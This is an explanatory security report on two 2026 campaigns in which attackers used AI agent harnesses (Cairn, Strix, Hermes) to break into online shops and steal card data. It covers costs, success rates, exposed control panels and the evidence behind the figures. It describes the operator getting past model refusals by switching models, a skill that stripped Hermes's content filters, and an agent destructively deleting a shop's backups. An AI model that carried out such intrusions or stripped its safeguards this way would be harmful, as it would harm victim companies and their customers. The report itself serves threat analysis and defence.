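# How Gambit Security and NorForge observed AI-agent hacking campaigns in September and October 2026

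## The two campaigns and who observed them

Satter (2026) reported for Reuters on 19 October, in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched. AI agents did almost all of the work. These are language models that plan and carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The researcher, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, could watch because the hacker had left the web pages for directing the agents open to anyone who found them.

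Another company, Gambit Security, had described a similar campaign about four weeks earlier. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), published on 22 September, described how someone writing in Chinese had used AI agents to attack hundreds of online shops. Eyal Sela's team at Gambit had recovered a server that the attacker used, and they reconstructed the campaign from what they found on it. Fagerland did the live watching that Reuters described in October, and Satter credited it to him alone.

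The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the instructions were in Chinese, the targets were mostly online shops, and the attacker used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Satter's article also mentions Gambit, but only for two earlier findings. One, from August, was about Russian-speaking extortionists who used the AI tool Cursor to get into seven organizations. The other was the September finding.

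Gambit's published report led to the second discovery, as Fagerland describes in *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), which he signed with only his first name. Sela had named the programs that the attacker was running. Fagerland knew that such programs often come with a web page for operating them, and that users often leave the page unprotected. He searched for such pages and found a different set of attackers at work.

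This report calls the campaign that Sela reported the Gambit case and the one that Fagerland watched the NorForge case. In both, "the operator" means whoever directs the agents, whether one person or several. Satter wrote of a single hacker, and Snorre used both "actor" and "group" for the people behind the same activity, but nobody has established how many people were involved.

### The two companies

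Gambit Security is a Tel Aviv start-up that worked out of public view until 25 February 2026, when it issued a press release announcing $61 million from the investors Spark Capital, Kleiner Perkins and Cyberstarts (Gambit Security, 2026). Its product maps a customer's computer systems and backups and looks for gaps that would prevent recovery after an attack or a breakdown. The release also described how Gambit had used an attacker's logs to trace an attack on Mexican government bodies. The attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Gambit was therefore already working from attackers' own records when Sela, its director of threat intelligence, published the September report.

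NorForge is a Norwegian-led company, according to Colliander's article for the Swedish news site Realtid, *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026). The Verge called it an "AI security firm" in a passage that Slashdot's *A Hacker Broke Into John Deere, SharkNinja* (2026) reproduces. NorForge's principal threat researcher, Fagerland, has analyzed malicious software for nearly 30 years.

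Both firms stand to gain when other companies worry about AI agents, and both researchers gave advice that suits their employers' business. Sela concluded that organizations need a "resilience-first mentality", and Gambit sells resilience. In a remark that Colliander quotes from the Norwegian newspaper Adresseavisen, Fagerland recommended that companies automatically test everything they have online by running agents that do what the attackers' agents do. The advice may well be sound, but it is separate from what the two men observed, and their observations are better supported than the sales interest might suggest. Reuters reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity itself before publishing. Sela called his report interim and warned that it might contain a few errors.

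### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Case |
|---|---|---|
| July | Earliest activity that Gambit attributes to the campaign | Gambit |
| 10 to 15 September | The operator launches 105 attacks with Cairn; Gambit analyzes these days most closely | Gambit |
| 22 September | Sela publishes Gambit's report | Gambit |
| 25 September | The second campaign begins | NorForge |
| About 2 October | Fagerland starts to find the open web pages | NorForge |
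| 19 October | NorForge publishes its report, and Reuters its article | NorForge |

On 22 September Sela described the first campaign as still running, so the two campaigns may have overlapped. The firms' break-in figures still cover different events, because the period Gambit counted ended ten days before the NorForge case began. The same shop could have been a target in both campaigns.

Fagerland did not observe all of the NorForge case live. It had been going for about a week when he found the first pages, and he watched it for roughly the first half of October. Cairn lists finished tasks beside running ones, so he could presumably read back over the week he missed. Satter's count of attempted break-ins stops late in the week before publication.

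### Agents, harnesses and the records they leave

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone has to add software called a harness, which gives the model tools, memory and a goal, and keeps it working. For example, if the model outputs a request to open a web page, the harness opens the page, passes the contents back to the model as text, and prompts it for the next step. This cycle can repeat for hours. According to Sela, Cairn's work ends when the agents reach the objective, time runs out, or somebody stops it.

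The harness and the model usually come from different makers. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, a summary of the project's documentation, indicates that users connect Cairn to whichever language models they have access to. The quality of an attack therefore depends on both the harness and the model, which an operator can change separately. The operator in the Gambit case used three harnesses side by side: Strix to look for weaknesses, Cairn to carry out an attack from beginning to end, and Hermes to run the whole campaign. Of the three, only Cairn appears in both cases.

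The two firms found different records of this activity. Gambit found a staging server, a computer where an attacker keeps tools, logs and stolen data. Anyone with access to such a machine can examine the whole operation. Sela's team had logs from the harnesses, the messages the operator had typed, and some of the stolen data. But a staging server holds only the records that haven't been removed, and those of more than half of the Cairn attacks from 10 to 15 September were gone by the time Gambit looked.

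NorForge observed the agents through exposed control panels. A control panel is the web page where a Cairn user sets tasks and follows their progress, and it is exposed if anyone can open it without a password. Fagerland could open the page, read what the agents had written, and return later to see what they had added, all without recovering anyone's server. But a panel covers only Cairn, so an operator's work in other programs doesn't appear there unless someone enters it. An observer can therefore follow an attack step by step and still not learn what happened to the access afterwards.

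An exposed panel doesn't prove a crime either, because some penetration testers also use Cairn. Companies hire these specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Snorre found several of the testers' panels exposed, which he called "highly problematic" for their clients. After excluding those, he still had more than 20 panels that he judged likely to be malicious.

Both firms count compromises, meaning any unauthorized access to a system. A company is compromised whether an intruder reaches one forgotten support page or copies its customers' card details.

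### How Cairn works

How much a stranger can learn from a panel depends on what the agents have to write down, and Cairn's agents have to write down a great deal. Sela called Cairn an autonomous penetration testing engine. Snorre considers that description not entirely accurate, since Cairn can work on many kinds of problems. It suits any problem where the user knows the starting point and the goal but not how to get from one to the other. SourcePulse lists mathematical proofs among the possible uses.

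Each task is a project with an origin, which is the starting situation, and a goal. To get from the origin to the goal, the agents build a chain of facts and intents on a shared board. A fact is something an agent has found out, and an intent is a step an agent has chosen but not yet carried out. People can also put hints on the board.

Suppose an office printer has started producing blank pages. The origin is that the printer worked yesterday but prints nothing today, and the goal is a readable test page. One agent reads the board and posts an intent to check the toner. It checks, then posts the fact that the cartridge is more than half full. Another agent reads this and posts an intent to print the test page stored in the printer's own memory. The page comes out clean, and the agent posts that as a second fact. So the printer can print, and the problem is probably in what the computer sends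 to it. A person following the project then adds a hint that the office computers received new software overnight. An agent reads the hint, posts an intent to restore the old printer driver, restores it, and prints a readable page, which meets the project's goal.

The agents coordinate only through the board, and none ever gave another an order or sent it a message. SourcePulse calls this stigmergy, the biologists' word for how termites build together by responding to traces that other termites leave. No agent has a fixed role, such as toner inspector. Each one looks at the current state of the board, works out what it implies, and chooses and takes a step, the result of which changes the board for the others. If the toner check leads nowhere, the other agents need not repeat it.

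*An Accidental Blackboard*, an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, defines a blackboard as a shared memory that autonomous agents can read from and write to independently. It traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system, in 1980. Cairn also shows the memory on the user's screen, as a diagram of branching paths from the origin to the goal.

An exposed panel reveals so much because the agents can cooperate only by writing things down, so they must record whatever the others need, including plans that failed. Anyone who opened the printer project would see the fault, the toner check that didn't help, the successful repair, and the order in which they came. They could also tell roughly how much a human had contributed, because hints come from people, while facts and intents come from agents. The opening task is less reliable evidence of human involvement, since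 either a person or a script can supply it. Snorre believes that the most active operator he watched submitted many tasks automatically.

Cairn's "fact" label does not guarantee that an entry is true. SourcePulse describes facts as objective and confirmed, but an agent does the confirming. If the printer's toner gauge sticks at half full, the agent will post a false fact, and someone reading the board will have no way to notice. An agent that reports a successful break-in can be wrong in the same way. Sela raised this problem about the AI-written claims on the server that Gambit recovered. His team was able to check a substantial part of them against the stolen data and the shops' live websites, and found those accurate. Someone who has only the panel would need to look elsewhere for such checks.

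Cairn's author, who uses the name "le1xia0" on social media, has disowned its criminal use. The author acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In an earlier post on X, which Satter quotes, the author called Cairn "an innovative type of multi-agent architecture" that "was not designed for hacking attacks" and said harmful attacks were not the intention.

The general design fits that statement, and so do the project's terms, which limit Cairn to systems where the user has explicit authorization. However, Cairn first proved itself in penetration testing, at a contest for AI systems held by the cloud business of the Chinese company Tencent. According to SourcePulse, it was the only entrant to solve all 54 problems, although the complete system had first run that morning and had no specialized hacking tools. Its maker therefore had early and public evidence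 that a general problem-solver could break into computers very well. Penetration testers and criminals need much the same abilities from such a program, but testers have the consent of the target's owner, and Cairn's terms leave it to the user to make sure of that consent.

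## What Gambit Security reconstructed from the operator's server

On the attacker's staging server, Sela's team found the harness logs, the operator's messages, the stolen data, the attacker's tools and a record of what the operator had paid to use language models. An investigator who has such a server can connect a theft to the instructions behind it. Intruders who work by hand leave far fewer notes and seldom write down why they tried one thing before another, whereas the text that passes between a harness and its model often stays in the logs.

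Sela wrote that his team "recovered" the server. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), a repost of another website's article, the operator had left the attack infrastructure open on the internet. The account is second-hand, but such carelessness is not rare. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the security company SOCRadar reported on 30 November that it had found another card thief's open server, which held agent logs, scripts and stolen data. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, also worked from attackers' own records, analyzing prompts that Cisco's research group Talos had collected from their machines.

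Gambit reconstructed past events, whereas Fagerland could follow a break-in before its outcome was decided. The logs behind Gambit's cost estimate end around 15 September, a week before Sela published.

Some of the findings, however, were current. Sela described the campaign as still running, and his team had checked the shops' websites for skimmers, the code that copies customers' card details. Some skimmers were still there. Others were gone, but web scanners, which visit sites and record their code, had logged them earlier. A skimmer can keep copying cards even if the attacker does nothing more, so an investigator who finds one can conclude that customers are still at risk, but not that agents are still breaking into new shops.

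### The evidence behind the claims

Sela based his claims on the stolen data and tools, the skimmers his team had confirmed, and the logs, which include the agents' own reports of success. When the team could not check an agent's report against the data or a website, it looked in the attack's log for support, such as a reply from the victim's server that a request had succeeded or a list of what the agent had reached.

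This is a reasonable rule, but such a log is weaker evidence than a file of real card numbers, because it comes from the same machine as the agent's report and somebody still has to interpret it. SOCRadar had a similar difficulty with its server. According to ThreatRoundup, it had the agent logs and the stolen data but only medium confidence that Cairn's agents had extracted the cards.

Sela said his interim report might contain errors because the campaign was large, the data were incomplete and the analysis was at an early stage. He also expected the campaign's true extent to be greater than he had reported. That is likely because some records are missing, and deleted logs can hide break-ins. However, false reports of success from the agents would make the campaign look larger than it was. Constantin (2026) noted in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* that her publication,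 The Next Web, had not independently verified the findings.

### How the operator divided the work

| Harness | Main role | Language model | Activity in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | Searching for weaknesses | GLM 5.2, later DeepSeek V4 Pro | 146 runs on 138 hosts, 23 to 31 August |
| Cairn | Carrying out intrusions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 105 projects, 10 to 15 September |
| Hermes | Coordinating the campaign | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,951 human prompts in 260 sessions |

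The operator reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one account. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek did the scanning and ran the Cairn attacks, but Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, coordinated the campaign and did some of the hacking. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards*, is therefore only partly right.

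Strix is an open-source penetration testing tool. Its 146 runs add up to 633 hours of scanning, or a little over four hours each on average. They took 195 hours of elapsed time, so an average of more than three scans were running at once. A host is a computer or service with its own network address, and one shop may have several, so the 138 hosts may belong to fewer than 138 companies.

In *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт*, a Russian summary of Gambit's findings, Antipov (2026) reported that the operator preferred shops that ran custom software, evidently expecting them to be easier to break into. On one occasion the operator loaded 301 possible targets at once and told the agent to look only for severe weaknesses. Some of the Strix reports then became the starting point for Cairn.

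Cairn's agents were given an objective, such as administrator access, and chose their route as they went, so the routes mostly differed between victims. In one completed project, they got from the company's public website to its internal systems by combining weaknesses in several connected systems. No single weakness would have been enough, but each gave them enough access to find and use the next. Antipov describes a similar chain that ended with the agent decrypting stored card numbers.

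Sela wrote that the tools had shown more patience, persistence and creativity than most human attackers could sustain in such a campaign. The records support the claims of patience and persistence better than the claim of creativity, because hours of unbroken work can be counted, but creativity is a judgment about how the agents chose their routes. Those routes varied enough to rule out a single script that repeated the same attack everywhere.

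Hermes was the operator's console. It started and steered intrusions and gave tactical advice on how to use the access gained. It keeps a memory between sessions and can run jobs on a schedule. It also uses "skills", instructions for particular kinds of task that the agent can write and edit itself. Gambit found 121 skills on the server, 78 of them for attacks. Hermes also loaded a persona titled "SOUL - Red Team Operator", a text that tells the model what role to play. A red team attacks an organization with its permission to test its defenses, so the title would suit authorized work. It is unclear whether the persona made the model more willing to help.

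Newer models had refused the operator's requests, so the operator ran Hermes on Opus 4.6. The operator had also added a skill for removing Hermes's own content filters. Such filters offer little protection in an open-source program, because whoever runs the program can change it. A model's refusals are harder to remove because the model runs on someone else's computers, but in this campaign the operator could choose another model.

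#### How much the operator typed

The operator's 1,951 prompts average 7.5 per session, and Sela put the number at only a few per target. Most were short instructions to start an attack, take a general next step, or use new access in a particular way. In others, the operator checked the agent's work, for example by asking whether a piece of inserted code was too conspicuous. Even if the operator typed all the prompts within the seven weeks covered by Gambit's cost estimate, they averaged only about 40 a day.

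The number of prompts is a poor measure of how much a person decided, though. The operator's single decision to load 301 targets and restrict the search to severe weaknesses shaped hundreds of possible attacks. The persona and the skills also applied without anyone retyping them.

In its earlier investigation of the attack on Mexican government bodies, Gambit counted more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. In the August case, Russian-speaking extortionists used the programming tool Cursor. Many of the AI's commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Sela told Reuters that the AI had probably made those hackers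 "30, 40, 50 percent faster". In the September report, by contrast, he described harnesses that ran almost the entire attack themselves. When an attempt failed, an agent could look for another way in without waiting for a person's suggestion.

### What the attacks achieved

Gambit could examine 48 of the 105 Cairn projects that the operator launched from 10 to 15 September. The other 57 were no longer on the server. In the same six days, the campaign compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees", in Sela's words. When the agents got into a company, it usually took them less than a day, and often only a few hours.

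The figure of 27 break-ins is best read as a minimum number of victims, without a success rate attached. Dividing it by the 105 projects would give a rate of about a quarter, but Hermes also hacked some targets directly, outside Cairn, and two projects may have had the same target. If all 27 break-ins belonged to the 48 surviving projects, the rate among those would be 56 percent, and the outcomes of the other 57 would be unknown.

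The victims included a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline, a large distributor of industrial supplies and an online fashion retailer. Sela claimed only that the operator had "some level of access" to the four companies' assets, which does not imply that any passenger or guest data was stolen.

The largest quantified loss is at least 600,000 records of unexpired payment cards, all from two companies. This is among the better-supported findings because Gambit could examine stolen data instead of relying on an agent's description of it. US banks had issued 488,372 of the cards, or 79 percent, according to Antipov, which implies a total of about 618,000. Thousands more belonged to customers in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom.

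The operator exported those records from the two companies' systems. A skimmer instead copies each card as the customer pays, so the losses grow for as long as it stays on the site. The agents hid skimmers inside code that the shops' pages already loaded. At a US wine retailer, according to Constantin, they also left a task on the system that reinstalled the skimmer every two minutes, so restoring a clean copy of the website did not remove it.

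The number of sites with skimmers is less clear. Sela counted the websites of five companies at the start of his report. Constantin and Antipov, both summarizing that report, say that 19 of the named victims and more than 100 other websites had skimmers. The lower number may cover only the installations documented in the server's records, while the higher one may include skimmers that the team found by searching the web, but that is a guess. If 19 is right, the server's contents are the only evidence for at most eight of the 27 compromises.

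Antipov writes that Gambit found the other 100 or so websites in a further search and that they were connected to the same infrastructure. That is a good reason to suspect the same attacker, but it isn't evidence that AI agents broke into each of them, because a person could have installed some of the skimmers by hand.

In one case the agents did damage that the operator probably did not want. Hermes had an instruction to delete the original payment data from a shop's database after copying it. Antipov reports that at a bicycle retailer, the agent had created temporary tables to process the data. When it cleaned up, it selected tables by name too broadly and deleted 180 of them, including the shop administrators' backups. A card thief gains little by wrecking a shop, since a skimmer collects nothing if customers cannot pay. Sela wrote that the deletion and cleanup instructions could disrupt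 a company's operations, and had done so in some of the breaches.

### What the campaign cost

Gambit's cost estimate starts from a record of the OpenRouter account dated 25 August. By then the operator had spent $7,005.71 over four weeks, or about $250 a day. The agents' logs cover three more weeks, with about twice as many calls to the models each day. If a call cost the same as before, the later spending was about $500 a day, or $10,500 over the three weeks. Adding the two periods gives roughly $17,500.

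This estimate is near the top of Sela's range of $12,000 to $18,000. If the total was only $12,000, the last three weeks cost about $5,000, and the operator paid about the same per day as before for twice as many calls. That could have happened if the later calls were shorter or went to cheaper models.

The estimate covers only the use of language models, and the known spending comes from a single account. InternetUA cautions that the published costs may not include all the attacker's spending on preparing and maintaining the infrastructure. The estimate also excludes the operator's time, though each target took only a few prompts.

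The familiar figure of $25 is the average cost of a completed scan. The operator had reviewed the cost of 101 completed scans, which ranged from $3.13 to $79.31, with a mean of $25.46. A scan looks for weaknesses and is complete when the search ends, even if it has found nothing. If it finds a way in, the agents that use it cost extra. The 101 scans together cost about $2,570, between a seventh and a fifth of the estimated total, so most of the spending must have gone on other things, such as further scans, Cairn's attacks and running Hermes.

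Constantin correctly gave $25.46 as the average cost of a completed scan. The Jerusalem Post reported it as the cost of an attack, and Gambit's own title, with its "$25 a Company", is easily read the same way. Sela also had a separate basis for a figure of about that size. He divided the total cost among all the companies attacked and got between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars each. An average of $25 would mean 480 to 720 companies, which fits his description of hundreds of targets. But this is a cost per target, including the companies that kept the agents out.

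The cost per successful breach would be higher. A rough estimate from the published figures is $50 to $120 for each company compromised from 10 to 15 September. Gambit's range implies spending of about $240 to $520 a day during the last three weeks, or $1,400 to $3,100 for those six days if the spending was even, and at least 27 companies were compromised in that time. The real figure could be lower if there were more than 27, or higher if Strix had already scanned some of the same companies in August at additional cost.

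## What NorForge watched on the exposed control panels

Fagerland learned from Gambit's report which harnesses to look for, and searched for them with Shodan and Censys. These search engines connect to addresses across the internet and store what each one sends back. A harness with a control panel sends back a web page that has much the same features on every computer running the program, so a search for those features produces a list of the computers. Fagerland described his first searches as quick.

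Most of the harnesses Fagerland found required a login. Cairn's panels were among the most neglected, probably because Cairn doesn't come with one. In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, the developer slabb (2026) read the program's source code and then ran a copy with the attack mode turned off. The copy had no authentication, and slabb could read the entire blackboard. Anyone who puts Cairn on a rented server therefore has to add protection. Some of the Cairn panels Fagerland found were closed to outsiders, so their owners had presumably added it.

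Fagerland says he found the panels through a deliberate search, guided by a good lead. The search turned up only a handful of open Cairn panels at first, but he kept scanning, and new ones soon came online. Fadda (2026) wrote in *Dentro Cairn*, an Italian account of the case, that he came across the panels by chance.

He excluded panels that were empty or protected, appeared to be demonstrations, or belonged to penetration testers, which left more than 20 that he judged likely to be malicious.

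This judgment is fairly safe for a large panel. Hundreds of unrelated shops in several countries don't look like a tester's client list, particularly if the goal is to keep access to their payment systems. A small panel is harder to judge. Snorre published a picture of one with only a few projects, whose names did not identify the targets. An observer would have to open such projects and read the facts to learn whom the agents were attacking, and still couldn't see whether the target had signed a contract for a test.

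### How long the watch lasted

Fagerland watched the panels for about two weeks, or less for those that came online after he began. The figures for the most active campaign cover about three weeks because they include its first week, which he most likely knew only from stored project records. If the pace was even, about a third of the break-in attempts started before he began watching.

### What an open panel displayed

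| On the panel | What an observer could learn | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of projects | Which attempts were running or finished, and often the target | Attacks made outside Cairn |
| Opening task | The operator's instructions and aim | Who wrote them |
| Facts | Systems and weaknesses that the agents reported | Whether each report was true |
| Intents | What the agents would try next | Whether the operator was following |
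| Credentials | Passwords and keys that the agents had collected | Whether anyone had used them elsewhere |
| Goal status | Whether the agents reported success | What the operator did with the access |

The panels also put the victims at risk because they exposed credentials, including account passwords and API keys, which are the long codes that one program uses to identify itself to another. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge identified hundreds of these secrets on the panels, and an automated checking tool classified 11 percent of them as valid. Anyone could therefore have copied at least 20 or so working credentials. A secret can fail such a check because it has expired or the agent copied it wrongly, but also because the tool cannot test that kind, so some of the others may have worked too. NorForge redacted what it published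 and withheld the panels' addresses.

One task also exposed the operators' own root login, which gave full control of the server where the attacker collected stolen data. With that login, an outsider could have reached the kind of material that Gambit had. That would have meant logging in to someone else's server rather than reading an open web page, and NorForge based its published findings on the panels and on checks of the attacked sites.

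Snorre reproduced Cairn's diagram of an attack on a major US online retailer, in which some paths from the origin failed and one reached the goal. The agents recorded that they had met the goal by placing a webshell on the site, a small program hidden on a web server that lets an intruder return and run commands. The diagram does not show whether anyone later used the webshell.

### Cluster AIA0001

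Snorre grouped the panels into clusters that each seemed to be the work of the same people, judging by the choice of targets, the language and the wording of the instructions on the panels. Snorre numbered the clusters with the prefix AIA, for "AI Activity".

AIA0001 was by far the most active cluster. It used Chinese, and its 14 panels held more than 1,100 attack projects, an average of nearly 80 each. Snorre had high confidence that the cluster was malicious but was a little more cautious about its extent, calling the 14 panels "likely associated with this group".

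The group seemed to prefer one hosting network for its panels, registered to a company called Cgi Global Limited. By itself, this is weak evidence of a single group, because unrelated customers often rent servers from the same host. Similar instructions are better evidence, because two unrelated attackers might both target Japanese shops but are unlikely to describe the job in the same words.

The targets were many kinds of organization, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. A typical task also listed Canada. It described the targets as real online shops with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, presumably visits per month. According to the task, a check with Playwright, a browser automation tool, had shown that the shops accepted orders.

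Before Cairn's agents began, someone, or some program, had collected shops in four countries, estimated their traffic and tested their checkouts. The panel displayed only the shops that resulted from this selection. Selecting shops this way makes sense for a criminal interested in payments, because customers can enter card numbers only where the checkout works, and few will do so at a shop with little traffic. The selection also supports Snorre's view that the group largely automated the feeding of tasks to Cairn.

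Snorre thought the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later. It could have done so by installing skimmers or selling the access to other criminals, but these are guesses. The operator in the Gambit case had already begun taking card data, whereas an observer of AIA0001 could see agents making such theft possible without seeing any theft.

#### Which models the group used

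Satter reported that the campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. The evidence was the names of Cairn's workers, the agent processes that carry out the steps. According to Fadda, one name combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and another combined DeepSeek with OpenRouter, the service the operator in the Gambit case used to buy access to models.

Claude Code is a harness and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a language model, so the first worker name suggests that the group ran DeepSeek's model inside Anthropic's program or a compatible one. If so, Anthropic's own models may have done none of the hacking. Summaries can easily lose this distinction. *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026), for example, lists DeepSeek and Claude Code side by side under its headline as the tools of a mass hack.

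The worker names are only labels. In slabb's test, for example, the worker was called "mock-observer-1". According to Fadda, Fagerland warned that the names are clues and cannot confirm which model carried out each step. The identification of the same DeepSeek model in the Gambit case is firmer because Sela's team had the harness logs.

### The other clusters

AIA0001 had 14 panels, which leaves at least seven for everyone else if the total was "more than 20", as Snorre reported, or about ten if it was "about two dozen", as Satter did. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counted at least three groups using Cairn for lasting access and financial theft. Fadda also divided the activity into three clusters and attributed a different strategy to each.

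Satter described two of the other hackers. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and the other tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, where people buy, sell and often store digital currencies. He did not report that the robbery succeeded. An exchange is an attractive target because a thief who gains control of its funds can move the money directly, without having to use or sell stolen card numbers.

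As far as Snorre could tell, everyone behind the malicious panels wanted money, and he saw no obvious sign of state involvement. He added that hackers who work for a state presumably know how to secure a dashboard. His method could only find people who had left a panel open, so a careful group could have run Cairn throughout those two weeks without appearing in his results.

Within a month there was evidence of other uses of Cairn. On 12 November, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), about attackers who had used Cairn for break-ins. Such targets are more useful for spying than for card theft, although that doesn't prove that a government was involved. Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026),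 which appears to describe the same case, reported that the attackers spoke Chinese. Snorre's observation about money is therefore best read as describing only the careless users of Cairn in early October.

### The October figures

Satter's figures for the Chinese-speaking hacker run to late in the week before publication, or about 16 October. By then the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count when charging for the use of a language model.

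| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 companies ÷ 1,200 sites | About 8 percent |
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites | About $4 |
| Model cost per success | $5,000 ÷ 100 companies | About $50 |

The success rate is approximate partly because it divides companies by sites, and one company may own several sites. If the agents tried three of a company's sites and got into one, the success rate would be one in three by site but one in one by company. The company and site counts are also both minimums.

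The rate also depends on when the count stopped, because attempts from the last day or two had hardly had time to succeed. The campaign had lasted about 21 days, so the agents started on an average of 57 new sites a day. Leaving out the last two days of attempts would raise the rate to about 9 percent.

The count could also be too high if the agents reported successes that had not happened. According to Radar Digital, NorForge checked some of the compromises directly and found the intruders' access tools on attacked sites. Those checks make it very unlikely that the agents invented the whole campaign, but they don't confirm every one of the 100 or so reported successes.

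NorForge's own calculation used projects instead of sites. Radar Digital reports a success rate of about 10 percent and an average cost of about $5 per project, including those that failed or stopped early. Dividing $5 by 10 percent again gives $50 per successful project. That the two calculations agree adds little confidence, since both use NorForge's estimates of the same activity.

The project count (1,100) and the site count (1,200) need not match. The typical task described its targets in the plural, so one project may have covered several sites, and an operator can also start a second project on a site where the first one failed. The two counts may also have stopped on different days. The 10 percent figure is not a correction of the 8 percent figure. NorForge stressed that the groups it watched had different criteria for a finished operation. A group that counts a foothold as a success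 will record more successes than one that requires stolen money, even if its agents are no better.

The attackers in the later case that Mirko Zorz described had a much higher success rate. They got access or data at 10 of at least 19 organizations, which is at most 53 percent. Perhaps they chose their targets more carefully or gave each one more attention. The 8 percent comes from one campaign against a long list of shops, so it is a poor guide to what Cairn's agents would achieve elsewhere.

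The cost is the least certain of the October figures, because NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used. The price of a token also depends on the model, which NorForge knew only from the worker names. Any error in the estimated cost of a project changes the cost of a successful break-in by the same proportion. If a project cost $10 on average, for example, a successful break-in cost $100. Like Gambit's estimate, this one leaves out the operator's time and server rental.

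Still, $50 is at the low end of the $50 to $120 per compromised company that Gambit's figures imply for the earlier campaign. Gambit had a record of spending for part of that period, and its total included scanning and coordination as well as Cairn. Both estimates suggest that the models cost far less than a skilled person would charge for a day's work.

The $50 is an average over a large batch of attempts, most of which failed, so someone could not simply pay $50 for a break-in at a chosen company. A person who picked one shop and ran one project would spend about $5 and probably get nothing. The method is cheap for an operator who does not care which shops the agents get into, and AIA0001's long list of similar targets suits such an operator.

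The 23 hours are also an average. Radar Digital reports slightly under 23 hours for the main group's successful projects, measured until the agents reached their objective. Fadda wrote that the agents worked for hours and sometimes days, so some successes may have come much faster and others much more slowly. In the Gambit case, the agents usually got into a company in less than a day, and often in only a few hours. That doesn't necessarily mean those agents were better, because getting into a system can come well before reaching the project's objective.

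The agents worked on many sites at once. If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, about 55 attempts were running at a time, or four on each panel. The campaign could therefore produce nearly five break-ins a day even though each took most of a day. A human intruder who spent 23 hours on each site, one at a time, would have needed more than three years without sleep to get through the same list.

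### How skilled the agents were

One intrusion particularly impressed Fagerland. The agents started with a big company's public application but found no weakness in it. They then searched digital records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel that was reachable from the internet and had a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the flaw to make the server run malicious commands.

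"It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Satter. A script kiddie runs other people's ready-made attack programs without understanding them, and would probably have given up when the attack on the first application failed. The agents instead looked more widely at the company, found a more promising system, and kept adjusting their attempts until one seemed to work. Penetration testers routinely look for a company's forgotten systems, but Fagerland was surprised that agents could carry out a complex intrusion from beginning to end. He had expected them to need at least some supervision.

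The account relies partly on the agents' own report that the final step worked. It also describes a case that stood out, and many of the other intrusions were probably more routine. Fadda's heading for the agents' methods translates as "SQL injection, malicious uploads and a pinch of luck". In an SQL injection, an attacker sends a website text that its database runs as a command. A malicious upload is a harmful file that a site accepts as something ordinary, such as a product photo. Security specialists have known about both for decades. Finding such old mistakes in a hundred companies takes more thoroughness than ingenuity, but agents that do it are a serious problem for those companies.

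In November, another investigation produced better evidence of ingenuity. Paganini (2026) reported in *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* that Amazon had uncovered attacks on universities in which agents found a zero-day and gained root access without human guidance. A zero-day is a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists and nobody has published instructions for exploiting it. In what appears to be the same case, Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, located the weakness in an AI application for medical imaging. The agents had spent a day on failed attempts before they exploited it. This closely resembles the intrusion that Fagerland described. In both, the agents failed at first, kept going for hours and ended with something that no ready-made program could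 have supplied.

The agents in the October campaign nevertheless failed at more than nine out of ten sites. Some of those shops may have had good defenses, and at others the agents may have missed a weakness or run out of time. At about $4 an attempt, the operator had little reason to find out why one had failed before moving on to the next shop.

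## How the findings reached Reuters and how the companies were identified

NorForge gave Reuters its report before publishing it on Monday 19 October, the same day Reuters ran Satter's article, which it labelled an exclusive. Satter did not say how long Reuters had held the report, but his count of attempted break-ins ran to late in the previous week, so he or Fagerland was still updating the figures a few days before publication. An advance copy gives a journalist time to check a security firm's claims and approach the victims. It also gives the firm a far larger audience than its own website would.

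### From a redacted report to company names

The report did not name any victims. Snorre had heavily redacted his material, and he withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take them down. A second criminal who had a name or an address could have used the agents' notes to break into a shop that had not yet fixed the flaw.

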